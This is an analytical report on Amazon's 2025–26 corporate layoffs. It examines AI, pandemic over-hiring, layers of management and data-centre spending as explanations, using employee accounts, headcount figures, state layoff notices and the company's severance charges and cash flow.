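If these accounts are typical, AI had not taken over the work of the people who left, as Jassy also said. The accounts are not evidence against the idea that Amazon cut jobs because it expected AI to do the work later, since a company can act on a forecast that its own engineers consider wrong. Maria, a product manager whom Amazon laid off in January, believed Amazon was doing this. She told Bansal that once managers say they have automated two hours of someone's job, they have to turn that into savings on the job title. She called this "the unspoken math", which suggests that she inferred it rather than being told.

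Amazon disputes the general picture. Montana MacLachlan, a spokesperson, told Bansal that the vast majority of teams get a lot of value from the tools and that Amazon does not require teams to use them. Jassy's example of the six engineers who rebuilt the Bedrock software is also evidence against that picture, but he chose it to show a success, and Bansal's sources had reason to talk about failures.

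Usage figures can't settle the matter because some employees inflated them. In May 2026, employees told the Financial Times that colleagues were giving needless tasks to MeshClaw, an in-house AI tool, to increase their recorded use of tokens, the units of data that AI models process. Amazon had set a target for more than 80% of developers to use AI each week and had begun ranking token use on internal leaderboards, according to the Financial Times article *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*. Amazon told staff that the figures would not affect their evaluations, but several did not believe it. Amazon shut down one leaderboard, KiroRank, that month. A spokesperson told Tech Newsday (*Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*) that employees had built it as an experiment without formal approval. The inflated scores came to light after both rounds of layoffs,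 so there is no reason to think they misled anyone who planned the cuts.

Together, these reports rest on perhaps two dozen people at most, out of a corporate workforce of hundreds of thousands. Many were software engineers, whose work AI had changed early, and people with a grievance are more likely to contact a reporter. Because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot judge how much each was in a position to know, but none claimed to have helped decide which jobs to cut. They are still the best available witnesses to what happened in teams after colleagues left, which neither of Galetti's memos covers.

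### The open letter

In late November 2025, between the two rounds of layoffs, the staff activist group Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published an open letter to Jassy and his senior colleagues. The signatories objected to an "all-costs-justified, warp-speed approach to AI development" and demanded clean energy for data centres, a say for employees, and no AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation. To give employees a say, they asked for working groups of non-managers with real influence over "how or if AI-related layoffs or headcount freezes are implemented", according to the group's *Let's Bring AI Hype Back Down To Earth*.

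They also wrote that Amazon was forcing them to use AI "while investing in a future where it's easier to discard us". They said AI had brought higher expected output, shorter deadlines and orders to build AI tools for wasteful purposes. The pressure they describe matches what the anonymous employees told reporters, but some of them may have been among those employees.

*'Warp-Speed AI Approach Will Do Staggering Damage To Jobs & Earth'* (Kanchwala, 2025) reported an early count of 1,039 employee signatories. According to GeekWire, the number had passed 1,200 by the day of the January round of layoffs. The signatories, who did not publish their names, ranged from IT support technicians to Whole Foods cashiers. If all of them had been corporate employees, they would have made up about 0.3% of that workforce. Fear of reprisals probably kept the number down, so it is a poor measure of how many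 people agreed.

Amazon replied to part of the letter. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI* (Paoli, 2025) quotes Brad Glasser, a spokesperson, as saying it was "categorically false" that Amazon had abandoned its climate commitments. On AI and job cuts, he referred Paoli to Galetti's October memo. The memo was an odd choice if Amazon wanted to separate AI from the job cuts, because Galetti had given AI as a reason to be leaner in it.

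Two members of the group later spoke under their own names. At a Seattle city council committee hearing in June 2026, Patrick Schloesser, a software engineer at AWS, compared the 30,000 layoffs with Amazon's planned capital expenditure of $200 billion. He concluded that large technology companies were "desperate to build as much compute capacity" as they could, according to Rogelberg's *‘Big Tech is desperate’* (2026). He and his colleague Liesl Wigand supported tighter rules on data centres, and Schloesser also wanted a new tax on large layoffs.

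Schloesser gave the AI financing explanation, but he supported it with two figures that had been reported in the news. His job at AWS did not show him how Amazon sets its budget. Margaret Callahan, an Amazon spokesperson, responded that the company respected its colleagues' right to voice their opinions and had no plans to build data centres within the city limits.

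## Headcount, pandemic hiring and the claim of a record layoff

According to Nickelsburg, Amazon told reporters the cuts were partly to correct for over-hiring during the pandemic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) stated this explanation as fact in October. The usual evidence is that Amazon's workforce doubled, but most of the added employees worked in warehouses, and the cuts were to office jobs.

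### The doubling of the total workforce

Amazon publishes its total number of full-time and part-time employees in its annual reports. The figures below come from Notesmatic for 2017 to 2020 and from Stock Analysis' *Amazon.com, Inc. (AMZN)* (2026) for 2021 to 2025.

| Year-end | Employees | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 566,000 | – |
| 2018 | 647,500 | +14% |
| 2019 | 798,000 | +23% |
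| 2020 | 1,298,000 | +63% |
| 2021 | 1,608,000 | +24% |
| 2022 | 1,541,000 | −4% |
| 2023 | 1,525,000 | −1% |
| 2024 | 1,556,000 | +2% |
| 2025 | 1,576,000 | +1% |

Amazon's headcount doubled in two years, between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. Nickelsburg said in her radio report that the increase, from about 800,000 to 1.6 million, took five years. After 2021, headcount fell for two years, and at the end of 2025 it was still below its 2021 peak.

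Four in five new hires in 2020, when the workforce grew fastest, were "laborers and helpers", according to *Amazon diversity data shows divide remains between corporate, warehouse workers* (2021). This US government statistical category includes much of the warehouse staff. Some of the growth was unrelated to the pandemic. The Columbian reported in 2021 that Amazon's US headcount had nearly tripled in three years, largely because it was staffing warehouses, first for one-day delivery and then for the surge in online orders.

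Total headcount is also a poor guide to corporate layoffs. It fell by 67,000 in 2022, but Amazon planned to start notifying most of the office staff in its first big layoff on 18 January 2023. The drop must have come mainly from warehouses and delivery, which suggests that Amazon had cut much of its surplus staff there before it cut office jobs. In 2025 the total rose by 20,000 even though Amazon announced 14,000 corporate cuts that October. Chain Drug Review attributed the growth to continued hiring in fulfilment and retail.

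### Counts of the corporate workforce

The best evidence on Amazon's corporate hiring comes from internal figures that Theo Wayt reported in The Information. Corporate headcount more than tripled in five years, to around 415,000 at the end of 2022, and grew far faster than at Microsoft or Google's parent company, Alphabet. Cloud computing and advertising grew fastest, but almost every division at least doubled its staff.

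By those figures, Amazon had fewer than 140,000 corporate employees at the end of 2017. Its total workforce grew by a factor of 2.7 over the same five years, so corporate staff grew faster than warehouse staff and accounted for more than a quarter of the new jobs. The corporate growth that matters for the over-hiring explanation was therefore real, though the doubling of the total workforce does not measure it. However, Wayt's figures start more than two years before the pandemic and do not separate pandemic hiring from earlier hiring.

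His figure is also hard to reconcile with the usual one of around 350,000 corporate employees, which GeekWire gave in January 2023, only days after the date of Wayt's count. A news article from late 2022, reposted on the blog juliachencoding (2022), gave "more than 300,000 tech and corporate employees". That winter's layoffs cannot explain the gap, because subtracting all 27,000 from 415,000 still leaves 388,000. The two counts may use different definitions. For example, either could include or exclude customer service staff and salaried warehouse managers. The figure of 350,000 may also have been out of date already.

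In late 2024, Olsavsky, the chief financial officer, gave analysts no number for corporate headcount but said it was "down slightly year-over-year" and had been flat since the end of December, according to GeekWire.

*Amazon to cut 14,000 corporate jobs* (Iyer, 2025) gave a higher and apparently newer count of more than 360,000 for October 2024. The figure seems to come from Amazon's *Employer Information Report (EEO-1 Component 1)*, a form on which large US employers sort their staff into ten broad job categories. Amazon listed 4,152 executives, 83,506 other managers, 159,678 professionals, 15,046 technicians and 98,229 sales workers, which add up to 360,611. But the form covers only the United States, and many of the sales workers probably served customers in Whole Foods and Amazon's other shops. Leaving out sales workers and technicians gives about 247,000, which still includes managers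 who run warehouse shifts. Amazon warns in the report that the government's categories differ in many ways from its own.

| Date | Corporate employees | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | Under 140,000 | Worldwide, worked out from the reported tripling | The Information |
| Late 2022 | More than 300,000 | Worldwide, technical and corporate | juliachencoding |
| End of 2022 | About 415,000 | Worldwide, internal figures | The Information |
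| January 2023 | About 350,000 | Worldwide, before most of the 2023 cuts | GeekWire |
| October 2024 | More than 360,000 | United States only, probably including shop staff | Iyer |
| Late 2024 | No number given | Flat since December 2023 | GeekWire |

News reports on the October 2025 round, including Fortune's, still used 350,000.

### Whether corporate hiring outran the business

When Jassy announced the earlier layoffs in November 2022, he told staff in a message published by Amazon that the year's planning was harder because the economy was weak and "we've hired rapidly the last several years". Amazon had paused new corporate hiring two weeks before. It was now cutting jobs in devices and books and offering to pay some human resources staff to leave. In a second published message, in January 2023, Jassy gave the same two reasons for raising the total number of job cuts to just over 18,000.

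He announced about 9,000 more job cuts in March. In the message Amazon published, he wrote that most of its businesses had added many people over several years, and that this had "made sense" given how those businesses and the wider economy were doing. Like McClain, the workforce planner, he thought the company had hired the people it needed at the time. His notes are good evidence of rapid corporate hiring, but he did not call it a mistake.

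Amazon's corporate workforce grew faster than its sales between 2017 and 2022, as would be expected if the company had over-hired, but the difference was small. Net sales grew by a factor of 2.9, from about $178 billion to $514 billion, while corporate headcount slightly more than tripled. Amazon had roughly 810 corporate employees for every billion dollars of annual sales in 2022, compared with at most 780 in 2017.

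Sales then kept growing while corporate headcount did not. Stock Analysis's figure for revenue per employee implies 2025 sales of about $717 billion, 39% more than in 2022. If the 27,000 cuts brought corporate headcount down to 388,000 and it stayed there, Amazon had about 540 corporate employees per billion dollars of sales before the October round. Part of the fall in this ratio is due to inflation, since US consumer prices rose by roughly 30% between 2017 and 2025. In 2017 dollars the ratio would be about 700, still around a tenth below its level before the pandemic.

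This estimate assumes that Amazon added few corporate staff between late 2024 and October 2025, a period for which it gave no figures. Sales are also an imperfect measure of how many office workers a company needs. When AWS rents out more computer chips, its revenue can rise sharply without creating much extra work for recruiters or product managers. Even so, the estimate is evidence that the business had grown enough by 2025 to employ the people Amazon hired during the pandemic, without a large surplus.

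### Why Amazon might still have been correcting in 2025

A defender of the over-hiring explanation could reply that the first correction was small. The 27,000 cuts reversed less than a tenth of the corporate growth since 2017, and adding the 30,000 of 2025–26 brings the proportion to about a fifth. If much of the hiring was unnecessary, Amazon still had many excess jobs after the first cuts.

The way Amazon makes cuts could also have left some teams overstaffed. GeekWire described its practice of "single-threaded leadership", in which one executive runs one major project with a largely independent team. Amazon said in January 2023 that it had set no overall target for job cuts and had left leaders to review their own teams. Some leaders may have cut too little, and their superiors may not have noticed while sales were rising.

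Human resources is the division most likely to have kept a surplus of staff from the pandemic hiring. Amazon offered some of its staff there money to leave in November 2022, cut the division in January and March 2023, and was preparing to cut up to 15% of it in October 2025, according to Del Rey's sources. A company needs far fewer recruiters once its office workforce stops growing. But 15% of a division of just over 10,000 people is about 1,500 jobs, which is only a small part of the total cuts. A surplus in human resources also doesn't answer Knudson's question of why Amazon would have spent three more years paying people it did not need.

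Layers of management are a better answer. In late 2024 an Amazon spokesperson told NBC Boston that growth had left the company with more layers than before and that this was the right time to bring its structure "closer to our customers". If people leave and sales rise, a surplus of staff shrinks by itself, but surplus layers remain because each remaining manager still has a team and a place in the chain of approval. Jassy's three messages in 2022–23 discussed costs and the economy but did not mention layers. He took up the subject in September 2024, and the first cuts may have left the problem largely untouched because he had not designed them to solve it.

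On this account, pandemic hiring contributed to the recent layoffs indirectly, by helping to create the layers of management that Amazon later set out to remove. This fits Jassy's statements better than the claim that Amazon simply had too many people, but it does not explain why the mass layoffs came in October 2025. Amazon had known about the layers for at least a year and had met its target for reducing them without dismissing thousands of people. It also did not face the weak economy that Jassy had cited in 2022 and 2023. Something else must account for the timing of the cuts and probably for much of their size.

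### The cuts as a share of the workforce

The size of the layoffs relative to Amazon depends mainly on the choice of workforce.

| Jobs cut | Share of 350,000 corporate staff | Share of 415,000 corporate staff | Share of all 1,576,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 (October 2025) | 4.0% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| 16,000 (January 2026) | 4.6% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| 30,000 (both rounds) | 8.6% | 7.2% | 1.9% |

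Some news reports confused Amazon's corporate workforce with its total workforce. Michigan Public's *Amazon lays off thousands of corporate workers* (2025) described 14,000 jobs as about 4% of Amazon's workforce, which is true only of the corporate workforce.

Others put the 30,000 at "nearly 10%" of corporate staff, but it is 8.6% of a corporate workforce of 350,000. That workforce figure dates from before most of the 2023 layoffs. If Amazon had cut 27,000 of those jobs and replaced none, it would have had 323,000 corporate staff, and the share would be 9.3%, which would justify "nearly 10%". If the same 27,000 are subtracted from the internal count of 415,000, the share is 7.7%. The public figures support only a range of roughly 7% to 9%.

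### Whether it was Amazon's largest layoff

Nickelsburg called the October and January rounds, "taken together", the largest layoff in Amazon's history. In October, Entrepreneur's *Amazon Lays Off 14,000 Corporate Staff* had called that month's round only one of the largest. Iyer ranked the October round second, after 22,000 cuts in 2022, but that number matches neither the 18,000 nor the 27,000 cuts that Jassy announced.

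The claim of a record layoff depends on adding the 14,000 cuts of October 2025 to the 16,000 of January 2026. Neither round exceeds the 18,000 cuts of January 2023, which GeekWire called the largest layoff in Amazon's history at the time. However, Jassy wrote in his message that the 18,000 included cuts from the previous November, and he did not say how many. If the November cuts came to more than about 2,000, the January 2026 round was the largest set of new cuts Amazon had ever announced at once.

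If the recent rounds are counted together, the earlier ones should be too, which gives 30,000 layoffs against 27,000. When Jassy announced the last 9,000 of the earlier cuts in March 2023, he explained that some teams had not finished their reviews by late autumn. Galetti gave nearly the same explanation for her second round in January 2026. Each total therefore seems to have come from a single review that ran through the winter. By this measure Nickelsburg is right, and the recent layoffs were about 11% larger than the earlier ones, not counting smaller cuts later in 2026.

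Read literally, the 14,000 job cuts in Amazon's October memo are a net figure, while the 16,000 in January are a gross one. For example, if Amazon planned in October to add 3,000 jobs in growing areas, it would have had to cut 17,000 elsewhere.

This strengthens the claim that Amazon eliminated a record number of jobs. Jassy's 27,000 was also a gross figure, since he described roles the company would eliminate and said some businesses would still hire. The gross total for 2025–26 would be at least 30,000 and perhaps several thousand more. It is less clear that Amazon's corporate workforce shrank by more than it did in 2023. Hiring after January 2026 would offset some of the 16,000, and Amazon has not published how many people it hired or how many found another job inside the company.

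## Which jobs went and where, from government layoff notices

Amazon did not break down its job cuts by place or occupation, but it had to give some of this information to state governments. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires large employers to give notice of mass layoffs, and many states publish the notices. The notices from the states with the most available data cover about a third of the jobs Amazon cut in October and just over a fifth of those it cut in January.

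### How the notices work

The federal WARN Act applies to companies with at least 100 employees. They must file a notice when they lay off 50 or more people at a single site, according to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*. Under the statute, those people must also make up at least a third of the site's staff, unless the company lays off 500 or more there. Employers must give 60 days' notice. In California, the notice must go in writing to the affected workers, the state, the local workforce agency and the head of the local government, according to the state's Employment Development Department.

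Some states have stricter laws. New York requires employers to give 90 days' notice of a layoff that affects 250 full-time employees, or 25 if they are a third of the staff at the site (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). New Jersey and Maine also require 90 days, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Amazon Lays Off Thousands Amid Boosts in AI Investments*, which suggests that Amazon may have offered most US employees 90 days simply to comply with such laws. In Washington state, however, Amazon wrote that it was giving at least 90 days although the law required only 60, according to Dailyfly's *Nearly 2,200 Seattle-area jobs included in latest round of Amazon corporate layoffs*.

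Layoff notices can describe jobs in detail. Amazon's (2026) notice to Virginia's workforce agency about its store closures listed each site by code, with the job titles there and the number of people who held each one. One store had 30 junior food production associates and three retail managers. Such a list does not show who reported to whom or why the company chose those jobs.

Many cuts never appear in a notice because too few people lost their jobs at one site. Remote workers are also hard to trace. Amazon's October notice in Washington included more than 100, according to GeekWire. California's public list has separate lines for remote staff at some other companies, such as Pinterest, but not at Amazon, so Amazon either assigned its remote workers to an office or left them out.

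The notices, like Amazon's own totals, can overstate how many people leave, because they include staff who later move to another job inside the company, as GeekWire reported.

### The count by state

Washington, Amazon's home state, had the most cuts in both rounds. Amazon gave notice to 2,303 corporate employees there in October and 2,198 in January. More than 1,400 of the January group worked in Seattle and more than 600 in Bellevue. Washington's 4,501 cuts were 15% of the 30,000 that Amazon announced worldwide, close to the Seattle region's 14% share of its corporate workforce (about 50,000 of 350,000 employees).

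The Amazon office entries in California EDD's *WARN Report* add up to 1,540 job cuts at 41 sites in October and 1,025 at 27 sites in January. The state lists the closing grocery stores separately. Silicon Valley accounted for 42% of the office cuts in the first round and 65% in the second, while cuts in Los Angeles and Orange County fell sharply. GeekWire reported a similar change in Washington, where the January cuts were more concentrated in Amazon's main technology teams.

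VCPost's *Amazon Lays Off Nearly 700 Corporate Employees in New York City* (2025) reports that the October notices in New York covered 660 employees at nine Manhattan offices. The January figure is much lower and probably incomplete. Fox Business' *Hundreds of NYC roles reportedly included in Amazon’s job reduction plan* reports that Amazon gave notice to about 135 people at 1440 Broadway. It also cites a New York Post report that more than 100 others in the state had lost their jobs and that further filings would follow. The 135 are office workers, and Miami Herald separately lists the New York notices for store and warehouse closures.

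The *Amazon* page of US WARN layoff notices, a public dataset of state filings, lists a New Jersey notice for 72 jobs in Jersey City that were due to end on 26 January, the same date as jobs cut elsewhere in the October round. A second New Jersey notice covers 240 jobs in several counties that were due to end on 28 April. That date matches both the January round and the leaving date for shop workers, and the dataset does not show which group the 240 belonged to.

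| State | October 2025 round | January 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 2,303 | 2,198 |
| California | 1,540 | 1,025 |
| New York | 660 | 135 (probably incomplete) |
| New Jersey | 72 | Up to 240 (may include shop staff) |
| Total | 4,575 | 3,358–3,598 |
| Share of the cuts announced worldwide | 33% | 21–22% |

Virginia is missing from the table because its known notice covers shop workers rather than office staff, judging by the job titles in Amazon's letter. Virginia Works (2026), the state's workforce agency, recorded 691 affected Amazon employees at five places in the north of the state on 28 January. HQ2, Amazon's second headquarters, is in Arlington and had about 8,500 employees in January. The company told ARLnow, a local news site, that the October layoffs had no significant effect there. In January the chair of the county board, Matt de Ferranti, expected few job losses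 at HQ2, based on early conversations with Amazon, according to Virginia Business. The lack of a corporate notice only weakly supports both statements, because if HQ2 counts as a single site, Amazon could cut as many as 499 jobs there without having to file under federal law.

The rest of the cuts must have been in other states, at sites below the thresholds or abroad. ARLnow's *Amazon cuts about 16,000 corporate jobs in the latest round of layoffs* reports that Amazon did not say in January where it would cut the jobs. Aubrey's leaked draft mentioned colleagues in Canada and Costa Rica, so at least some AWS employees outside the United States were affected. The American notices do not cover Amazon's large offices in the UK, India and Luxembourg, so they cannot show whether the smaller American share in January means that Amazon cut more jobs abroad in that round.

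### Managers among the people cut

If the aim of removing management layers explains the cuts, managers should be overrepresented among them. GeekWire counted more than 500 manager-level titles among the 2,303 jobs in Washington's October notice, or about 22%.

Managers were somewhat underrepresented in Washington's October cuts by any available estimate of their share of Amazon's whole corporate workforce, though no exact figure exists. In the form Amazon filed with the US government for 2024, executives and managers made up 24% of the about 360,000 employees in the five job categories usually counted as corporate, or 35% if technicians and sales workers are left out. Morgan Stanley's estimate of 105,770 managers would be 30% of a corporate workforce of 350,000.

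Jassy's 2024 target was to raise the number of individual contributors per manager. Morgan Stanley's estimate implies that Amazon had 2.31 individual contributors per manager before the October round. If the proportions in Washington held for all 14,000 cuts, about 3,000 managers and 11,000 other employees would have left. The layoffs by themselves would then have lowered the ratio to 2.27, slightly further from the target.

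This calculation is rough, because Washington may not be typical and the government's category of managers includes people who run warehouse shifts. Job titles are also misleading, because a program or product manager usually coordinates a project and may have no direct reports. If GeekWire counted such people as managers, the true share of managers was lower than 22%.

Amazon could also have reduced the number of managers by moving some down a level, as it did in 2024–25. WARN notices do not record such moves. Removing a layer of management also does not require dismissing many people. If one senior manager stands between a director and six team leaders, cutting that job shortens the chain of command for everyone below.

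The January notice offers somewhat more evidence that Amazon was cutting layers of management. GeekWire found a significant number of "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" titles in software and product teams, and concluded that Amazon was removing layers of oversight as well as individual contributors. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* lists directors of finance, software development, research science and design among those who lost their jobs. Neither report gives a total for managers, so they don't show whether managers made up a larger share of the layoffs in January than in October.

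### Engineers and other staff

Software engineers were the largest group in both of Washington's notices. They held more than 600 of the jobs cut in October, just over a quarter of the total. In January, more than half of the cuts were in product and engineering teams. The Almanac reported that 73 of the 161 people given notice in East Palo Alto and Mountain View, California, were software engineers.

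The share is higher if other kinds of engineer are included. NDTV's *Amazon Laid Off Over 1,800 Engineers In Record Job Cuts In October* (2025) based its count of more than 1,800 on notices in states including Washington, California, New York and New Jersey. If the count covers only those four states, engineers were about 39% of the 4,575 people in the October notices.

Amazon has not published how many engineers it employs, so these figures do not show whether it cut them disproportionately. Engineers are probably one of the largest groups in its Seattle offices, in which case they would be near the top of the list in almost any broad layoff there. GeekWire connected the October cuts with the spread of AI coding tools, including Kiro, which Amazon had introduced three months earlier. The timing is consistent with AI replacing engineers, but job titles do not show how much of their work a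 tool could do. The cuts would also be consistent with Amazon saving money to spend on AI, since engineers are expensive.

Cutting layers of management does not by itself explain why Amazon laid off engineers who managed nobody. The October layoff notice from Washington State listed between three and four other jobs for each manager-level job.

The best reply is that Amazon was merging teams, which also makes some non-managers redundant. Suppose two teams maintain similar software, and each has a manager, a program manager and six engineers. The merged team needs only one manager and one program manager. If it keeps only one version of the software, it may also need two fewer engineers. Amazon would then cut one manager and three other people, close to the proportion in Washington.

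This reply is strongest for people whose jobs depend on the number of teams and managers. CRN reported that product and project managers were among the largest groups in the January notice after software developers, and that dozens of administrative and executive assistants also lost their jobs. Many people in these roles organise the meetings and approvals that Jassy complained about, even if they manage nobody.

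The executives' account explains the engineering cuts less well. In January Amazon cut jobs at all three of its ordinary software engineering grades, including the most junior, where engineers don't manage anyone. Dropping duplicate software is also a decision to do less work, which a company can make without changing its structure. A reorganisation could explain some of these cuts, but not why Amazon dismissed so many engineers instead of moving them to work it wanted done.

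The cuts reached so many other kinds of work that no single explanation is likely to cover them all. In October Amazon cut recruiters and human resources staff, which would make sense if it had hired too many people or planned to hire fewer. It also cut jobs in its gaming division, which NDTV counted among the hardest hit, and there it may have been leaving a weak business. Legal, tax and advertising sales jobs were on the October list but largely absent in January.

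### New York's question about automation

Since March 2025, New York's WARN notice form has included a box for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers who tick it must name the technology. Amazon did not tick it, according to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026). Neither did any of the more than 160 companies that filed in about the first year, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

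Amazon's answer agrees with Jassy's statement that AI had not driven the October cuts, and a company might be expected to take a statement to a government department more seriously than a remark to a journalist. But every company gave the same answer, so the form is of little use for telling them apart. Either automation contributed to none of these layoffs, or some employers did not report it.

The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) gives several reasons why employers might leave the box empty even if AI played a part in layoffs. The state added the question without changing the law, so a company may think that answering is optional, though Gutstein and Uddin call the box mandatory. The state has not clearly defined automation. Employers may also be unsure whether the question covers layoffs to which technology contributed or only those it caused alone. Before the form changed,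 Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) raised a simpler possibility, that companies might not want to admit that AI had led to layoffs.

The empty box counts most directly against the claim that AI tools had already taken over the work of the New York staff. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that jobs were cut because AI was expected to do the work later, since an employer who cut a job for that reason could reasonably answer that automation had not caused the loss. The box does not cover cuts made to fund AI, because spending money on data centres does not automate the jobs cut to help pay for them.

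A bill before the New York legislature would require employers with at least 50 full-time workers in the state to give notice of job losses caused "in whole or in substantial part" by introducing or expanding AI or other automation. They would have to describe the tasks affected and name the supplier, and a wilful violation could cost up to $10,000 a day. A description of tasks would be better evidence than a ticked box, because workers could dispute it. But a company that cut jobs to pay for data centres would not have to give this notice.

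### The effect on Seattle

The two rounds removed about 9% of Amazon's corporate jobs in the Seattle region, if nearly all the Washington cuts were in that region. The Seattle Times (2026) counted almost 9,800 technology layoffs in the state between January 2025 and early February 2026. Amazon's two rounds made up the largest share, about 46%, and Microsoft's more than 3,200 cuts in 2025 made up about a third. Meta, T-Mobile, Expedia and others accounted for the rest.

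On the day of the January round, Nickelsburg reported that layoffs at Amazon, Microsoft and other technology companies had driven unemployment in the metropolitan area to 5.1%, well above the national rate. Amazon's October and January cuts can have contributed very little to that figure, because the October group stayed on the payroll until 26 January and the January group had only just received notice. Official statistics generally count people on paid leave as employed. Microsoft's 2025 cuts, earlier cuts at Amazon and generally weak hiring are more plausible causes.

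Even after everyone had left, 4,500 unemployed people would directly add only about 0.2 percentage points to the metropolitan area's unemployment rate, because its labour force is more than two million. Some would find work quickly or move away, while others would spend less, putting other people's jobs at risk.

The same timing problem applies to the number of jobs in the area, which fell by 12,900 in 2025. The Puget Sound Regional Council, a local planning body, says this was the first annual decline since 2009. The figure covers all industries.

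Shops and restaurants near the offices would have noticed the cuts sooner. Many small businesses there had welcomed Amazon's five-day office rule in 2025 because it brought them customers. Employees laid off in January stopped coming to work immediately, although Amazon kept paying them, so the businesses lost that trade about three months before the first salaries ended. Seattle's office vacancy rates were already at record highs.

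The cuts could also reduce Seattle's tax revenue. Jon Scholes, president of the Downtown Seattle Association, told GeekWire that the technology industry had "bolstered the tax coffers" and helped fund housing, public safety and economic development for about 20 years. Since 2021 Seattle has taxed large employers on their highest salaries, so it loses revenue directly when they cut well-paid jobs in the city. Scholes did not estimate the loss from Amazon's cuts, but said he hoped the pain would be short-term.

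## What the financial accounts show

Amazon charged most of the cost of the layoffs to the quarter that ended on 30 September 2025, four weeks before it announced any layoffs. Its accounts can also be used to compare what the cuts probably save with what the company spends on data centres, which is the main test of whether the layoffs are helping to pay for AI.

### The severance charges

A severance charge is the cost of paying departing staff, and it lowers profit in the quarter in which a company records it. Amazon (2025) recorded $1.8 billion in "estimated severance costs primarily related to planned role eliminations" for the third quarter of 2025, and Amazon (2026) recorded another $730 million for the fourth. The year's total was about $2.7 billion, according to the *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in Amazon's annual report, so only about $170 million was recorded in the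 first half.

US accounting rules distinguish between two kinds of severance. If a company offers special terms for a single layoff, it generally can't record the cost until it has told employees about them. If it pays severance under a standing policy or an established practice, it must record the cost once the payments are probable and it can estimate them, even if it hasn't told employees yet. Amazon told its staff on 28 October, after the third quarter had ended, so it evidently applied the second rule to that quarter.

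To record the cost of the layoffs in its third-quarter accounts, Amazon had to consider them probable by 30 September and have a rough idea of how many people would leave and what each would cost. It did not need a list of names, and it could refine the estimate until it published the accounts a month later. The decision therefore dates from September at the latest, at least two weeks before Del Rey reported that cuts were coming in human resources. Events in October could have changed the size of the layoffs but did not cause them.

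All three of Amazon's segments bore part of the third-quarter charge, including AWS, which made about 35 cents of operating profit on every dollar of sales that quarter. This is evidence against the view that the corporate cuts were, in general, meant to exit weak businesses, and it is consistent with the view that they were meant to remove layers of management. Amazon did not say how much of the charge fell on each segment, so AWS's share may have been large or very small.

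### Whether the first charge covered some of the January cuts

If each charge covered the round of layoffs that followed it, the October cuts cost about $129,000 per role ($1.8 billion over 14,000) and the January cuts about $46,000 ($730 million over 16,000). A gap that wide is hard to believe, because Amazon offered the two groups similar terms and more than half of the January cuts in Washington state were in product and engineering teams, where salaries are high.

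The two charges total $2.53 billion, or about $84,000 for each of the 30,000 roles. At that rate, the third-quarter charge would have covered about 21,000 people, including everyone in the October round and about 7,000 of those who lost their jobs in January.

The accounts for 2026 support this reading. At $129,000 per job, the January cuts would have cost about $2.1 billion, leaving about $1.3 billion to record after the end of 2025. But Amazon (2026) listed no severance charge when it announced its first-quarter results, although it had listed a smaller charge of $730 million three months earlier. Its February forecast for that quarter included about $1 billion of extra costs in its satellite business but did not mention severance. Amazon (2026) listed no such charge for the second quarter, and Amazon (2026) listed none alongside operating income for the third. Smaller amounts could still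 be included in ordinary payroll costs, because the company separately lists only large items in its results.

The high cost per role in October could also have other explanations. Amazon gave the 14,000 as a net figure, so if it cut about 21,000 jobs and planned to fill 7,000 new ones, the cost per role would fall to $84,000 without counting any of the January cuts. But that would not explain why the cost per role in January looks so low.

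Amazon may also have overestimated the first charge. Some employees found other jobs inside the company and needed no severance. Amazon would have corrected for them in the fourth quarter, so the $730 million could be the net figure after that correction. If the first estimate was $600 million too high, each round would have cost about $85,000 per role. But an error of a third would be large for a company that had laid off 27,000 people less than three years before.

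The number of people the severance covered is also uncertain. Amazon recorded part of it under "Fulfillment", a category that includes warehouses, customer service and physical shops, so some of the money may have been for workers not counted in the corporate totals. Severance also costs more in some countries than in others, and Amazon has not said how many of the cuts in each round were abroad.

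The most likely explanation is still that Amazon expected by September to cut considerably more than 14,000 roles, which makes the leaked figure of 30,000 more credible as a real target. But it probably had not settled the whole January round. If it had, almost all of the cost would have belonged in the third quarter, leaving little to charge in the fourth. This matches Galetti's statement in January that some teams had only just finished their changes.

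### The write-down of the stores

Amazon recorded about $1.3 billion of impairments in 2025. This included $610 million in the fourth quarter, mainly for the property, equipment and leases of physical stores. Most of it was recorded in the North America segment.

That quarter ended 27 days before Amazon announced that it would close the Fresh and Go chains. A company has to check whether a shop will earn back its book value if the shop is trading badly or the company expects to close it long before the end of its planned life. The impairment means Amazon no longer expected the stores to recover what it had spent on them, but it does not prove that the company had decided on the closures by December 31.

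The store closures therefore meet one of the tests for exit from a weak business. The impairment is weaker evidence about the office jobs. It equaled about 2% of North America's operating income for the year, and it freed no cash because Amazon had already spent the money on building and fitting out the shops. Any cash savings would come from no longer running them, but outsiders cannot calculate the amount because Amazon does not report Fresh and Go as a separate business.

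### Capital expenditure and free cash flow

If the restructuring was helping to finance AI, capital expenditure should have been outgrowing the cash available to pay for it. Free cash flow shows whether it was. It is the cash from a company's operations minus its spending on property and equipment, after deducting incentives and proceeds from property and equipment sales from that spending. The table gives Amazon's full-year figures in billions of dollars.

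| Twelve months to | Cash from operations | Net purchases of property and equipment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 112.7 | 65.0 | 47.7 |
| December 2024 | 115.9 | 77.7 | 38.2 |
| September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 |
| December 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 |
| March 2026 | 148.5 | 147.3 | 1.2 |
| June 2026 | 161.4 | 169.0 | −7.6 |
| September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

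In the year before Amazon recorded its first large severance charge, cash from operations rose by $18 billion, but spending on property and equipment rose by $51 billion, so free cash flow fell by more than two-thirds.

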